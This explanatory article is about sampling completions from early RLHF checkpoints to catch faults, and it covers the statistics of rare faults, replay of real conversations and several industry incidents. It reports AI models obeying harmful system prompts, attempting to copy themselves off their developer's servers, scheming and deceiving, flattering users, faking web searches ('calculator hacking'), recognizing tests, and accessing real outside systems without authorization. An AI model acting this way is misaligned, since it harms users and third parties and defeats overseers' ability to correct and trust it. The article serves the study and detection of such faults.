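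Sampling the same prompts again after each change shows whether the fault has become rarer. It helps to change one thing at a time. Adding demonstrations and new comparisons together may well fix the fault, but the developer won't know which one did it or whether the other caused a problem elsewhere.

### What Anthropic found in early snapshots

Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 throughout fine-tuning. The Claude 4 system card (2025) describes several faults in early snapshots, often with a cause and a fix.

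The most serious fault was that early snapshots obeyed harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. When told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the snapshots placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information. In another test, they were told to act as a medical advice app and help sell sham products, and they complied in almost every case. The team investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

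| Fault in early snapshots | Cause | What Anthropic did | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed harmful system prompts | A missing dataset, though probably not that alone | Restored the dataset and changed the alignment fine-tuning in several ways | Very rare |
| Invented details from a fictional experiment about a deceptive AI | About 150,000 published transcripts in the pretraining data, without the prompts that explained the fiction | Trained on prompts from the experiment, with answers based on an earlier model's behaviour | Mostly gone |
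| Continued harmful text that a user had written as the start of its answer | Not reported | Added targeted training | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Continued an attempt to copy itself off Anthropic's servers if it believed one was under way | Ordinary training barely penalized it | Added targeted training very late | Largely still present |

Each cause lies in a different part of the pipeline, although some of the faults could look alike in a transcript. More RLHF on the existing prompts would probably have done little to make up for the missing dataset, and it evidently did little to reduce the attempts at self-copying. Anthropic could trace the invented details to pretraining because they included recognizable names, such as that of a fictional chicken company. Most faults leave no such clue, so a developer may have to test a suspected cause by removing or restoring the data.

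These findings also depended on the test prompts. The obedience consistently required a custom system prompt, so a sample of plain chat requests would not have shown it. The invented details appeared mostly in answers to questions about animal welfare, or when the prompt used the experiment's unusual reasoning format.

Early snapshots can also give too bleak a picture. The earliest ones were often incoherent and behaved very differently from one episode to the next. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributes most of that result to the obedience problem, which it hadn't yet fixed, and believes, based on its own similar tests, that the final model is in line with other released models. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. When an early sample reveals a serious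 problem, the developer should keep the exact test and rerun it after the fix.

### Faults too rare to appear

If 300 independent samples contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no faults is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. More generally, zero faults in $n$ samples rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

Several completions of one prompt are not independent, since some prompts provoke a fault nearly every time and others never do. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the faults of two completions of the same prompt, then $m$ completions each of $k$ prompts are worth about

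$$\frac{mk}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. Sixteen completions of 19 prompts make 304 in total, but with $\rho$ at 0.5 they are worth only about 36, and finding no fault would leave rates of up to about 8% possible. A developer who wants to know how common a fault is should therefore use many prompts with a few completions each. Comparing the scores of faulty and clean answers needs many completions of the same prompt.

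Some real faults occur in far fewer than 1% of responses. One is "calculator hacking", which appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the fault in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from the later GPT-5.4 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). At that rate, 300 samples would have only about a 10% chance of including a case, and it would take around 8,500 samples to be 95% sure of seeing one.

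Even a very large sample can miss a fault if it leaves out the data containing that fault. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests that Anthropic had believed were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. A fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked. A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

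### Faults that haven't developed yet

An early sample can accurately show how the policy behaves at that point without revealing problems that develop later. In Shen and colleagues' first run, test scores began to decline only after thousands of steps, and the variety of the model's responses fell continuously during RLHF, so a check at step 50 would have found little sign of either problem.

A fault too rare to show up in early samples can still become common. The fault in the earlier example rose from 0.01% in the starting policy to 69% at the optimum, yet 300 samples from the starting policy would contain no example of it 97% of the time. The memorised answers in Deng and colleagues' runs also appeared in only a few programs at first.

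Longer and more varied use can also reveal behaviour that a quick check misses. Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen alignment assessments in parallel. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's alignment assessment, reports that these tests did not catch the most concerning behaviours.

It makes sense to keep sampling and reading completions throughout the run, and to do so more often once the reward or the KL divergence starts rising quickly. Using the same fixed prompts each time makes the checkpoints comparable, and adding a smaller set of fresh prompts gives some protection against missing a fault that the fixed ones don't provoke. Readers should see the highest-scoring completions from each checkpoint as well as random ones, because a new way of exploiting the reward model will tend to show up first in the highest-scoring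 ones.

### When the graders miss the same fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. It had been through a substantial review, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

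The automatic evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before a release. Its expert testers hadn't specifically flagged flattery, but some had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

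Part of the explanation is that training and testing relied on similar evidence. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to like flattery, both the reward and the test will favour it, and testing with more users will only make the result look more certain.

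Best-of-16 comparisons have the same weakness. If labelers prefer flattering answers, the reward model will learn to prefer them too, and similar people will then approve of its picks. At least some of the judges should therefore have different information or instructions from the people who supplied the training comparisons. Comparing answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion can also reveal flattery that a reader who sees only one answer may miss.

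OpenAI also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually. The final combination needs to go through the check too, even if every part has passed.

Deciding how much weight to give vague doubts is harder. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky when many other signals look good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgments, even when the metrics look good. For an early checkpoint, a sensible middle course is to investigate the doubt. A tester who finds the tone slightly off can collect 20 examples for other readers to compare with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. This takes a few hours and is far less trouble than having to withdraw a release.

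### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. There was little sign of this in Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over 414 transcripts from its audits of the final model and found 5 in which the model might have remarked on the artificial setting.

Recent models think about tests far more often. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study. The institute's own study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor as weakening. The figures for the two Claude models come from different tests and count different things, so the difference between them doesn't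 measure the size of the change.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic also looked for cases where this awareness did affect behaviour, using interpretability tools to examine what Mythos 5.2 represented internally during its audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can say how much to adjust a fault rate measured in the audits.

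Bad behaviour in a sampled completion should be taken seriously, even if the model seems to think it is in a test. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight.

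### Replaying real conversations

The prompts in an early check can come from real users, which makes them harder for the model to recognize as a test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. Automatic graders then labeled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

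The team asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. The copies classed 5.12% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real conversations and far below the rate for conventional evaluations, which was at least 98.9%. GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 26.8% of one set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.007% of the replayed conversations.

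The replays also forecast changes in misbehaviour better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The difficult prompts are useful for stress-testing, but a model can improve on them without improving in ordinary use.

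The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were closer in only 11 of 20 categories than an assumption that rates would not change, and they were no more accurate on average. The largest miss was calculator hacking, which the team expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses but which was about 21 times as common. The largest errors seem to have come mainly from differences between the replay and live environments, such as how their tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

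This suggests how to use replays on early checkpoints, though OpenAI tested them on models that were nearly ready for release. A developer can replay the same conversations through the starting policy and an early checkpoint to see which faults have become more common. That comparison should be more reliable than an estimate of how often users will eventually see each fault, because both models run in the same environment, so some errors will cancel out. It still needs enough conversations for each category of fault, since a change from 2 cases to 4 could easily be chance.

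A developer without users can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to decide a close choice between checkpoints.

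Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the check is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment, the team had a language model simulate the tools' responses for coding agents. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator worked without these resources.

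Replaying recorded conversations can't reveal a fault that those conversations never provoke. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, and old conversations contain no requests for abilities that earlier models lacked. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only once people use a model, and describes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. A developer can add the prompts that led to those failures to the next round's held-out set.
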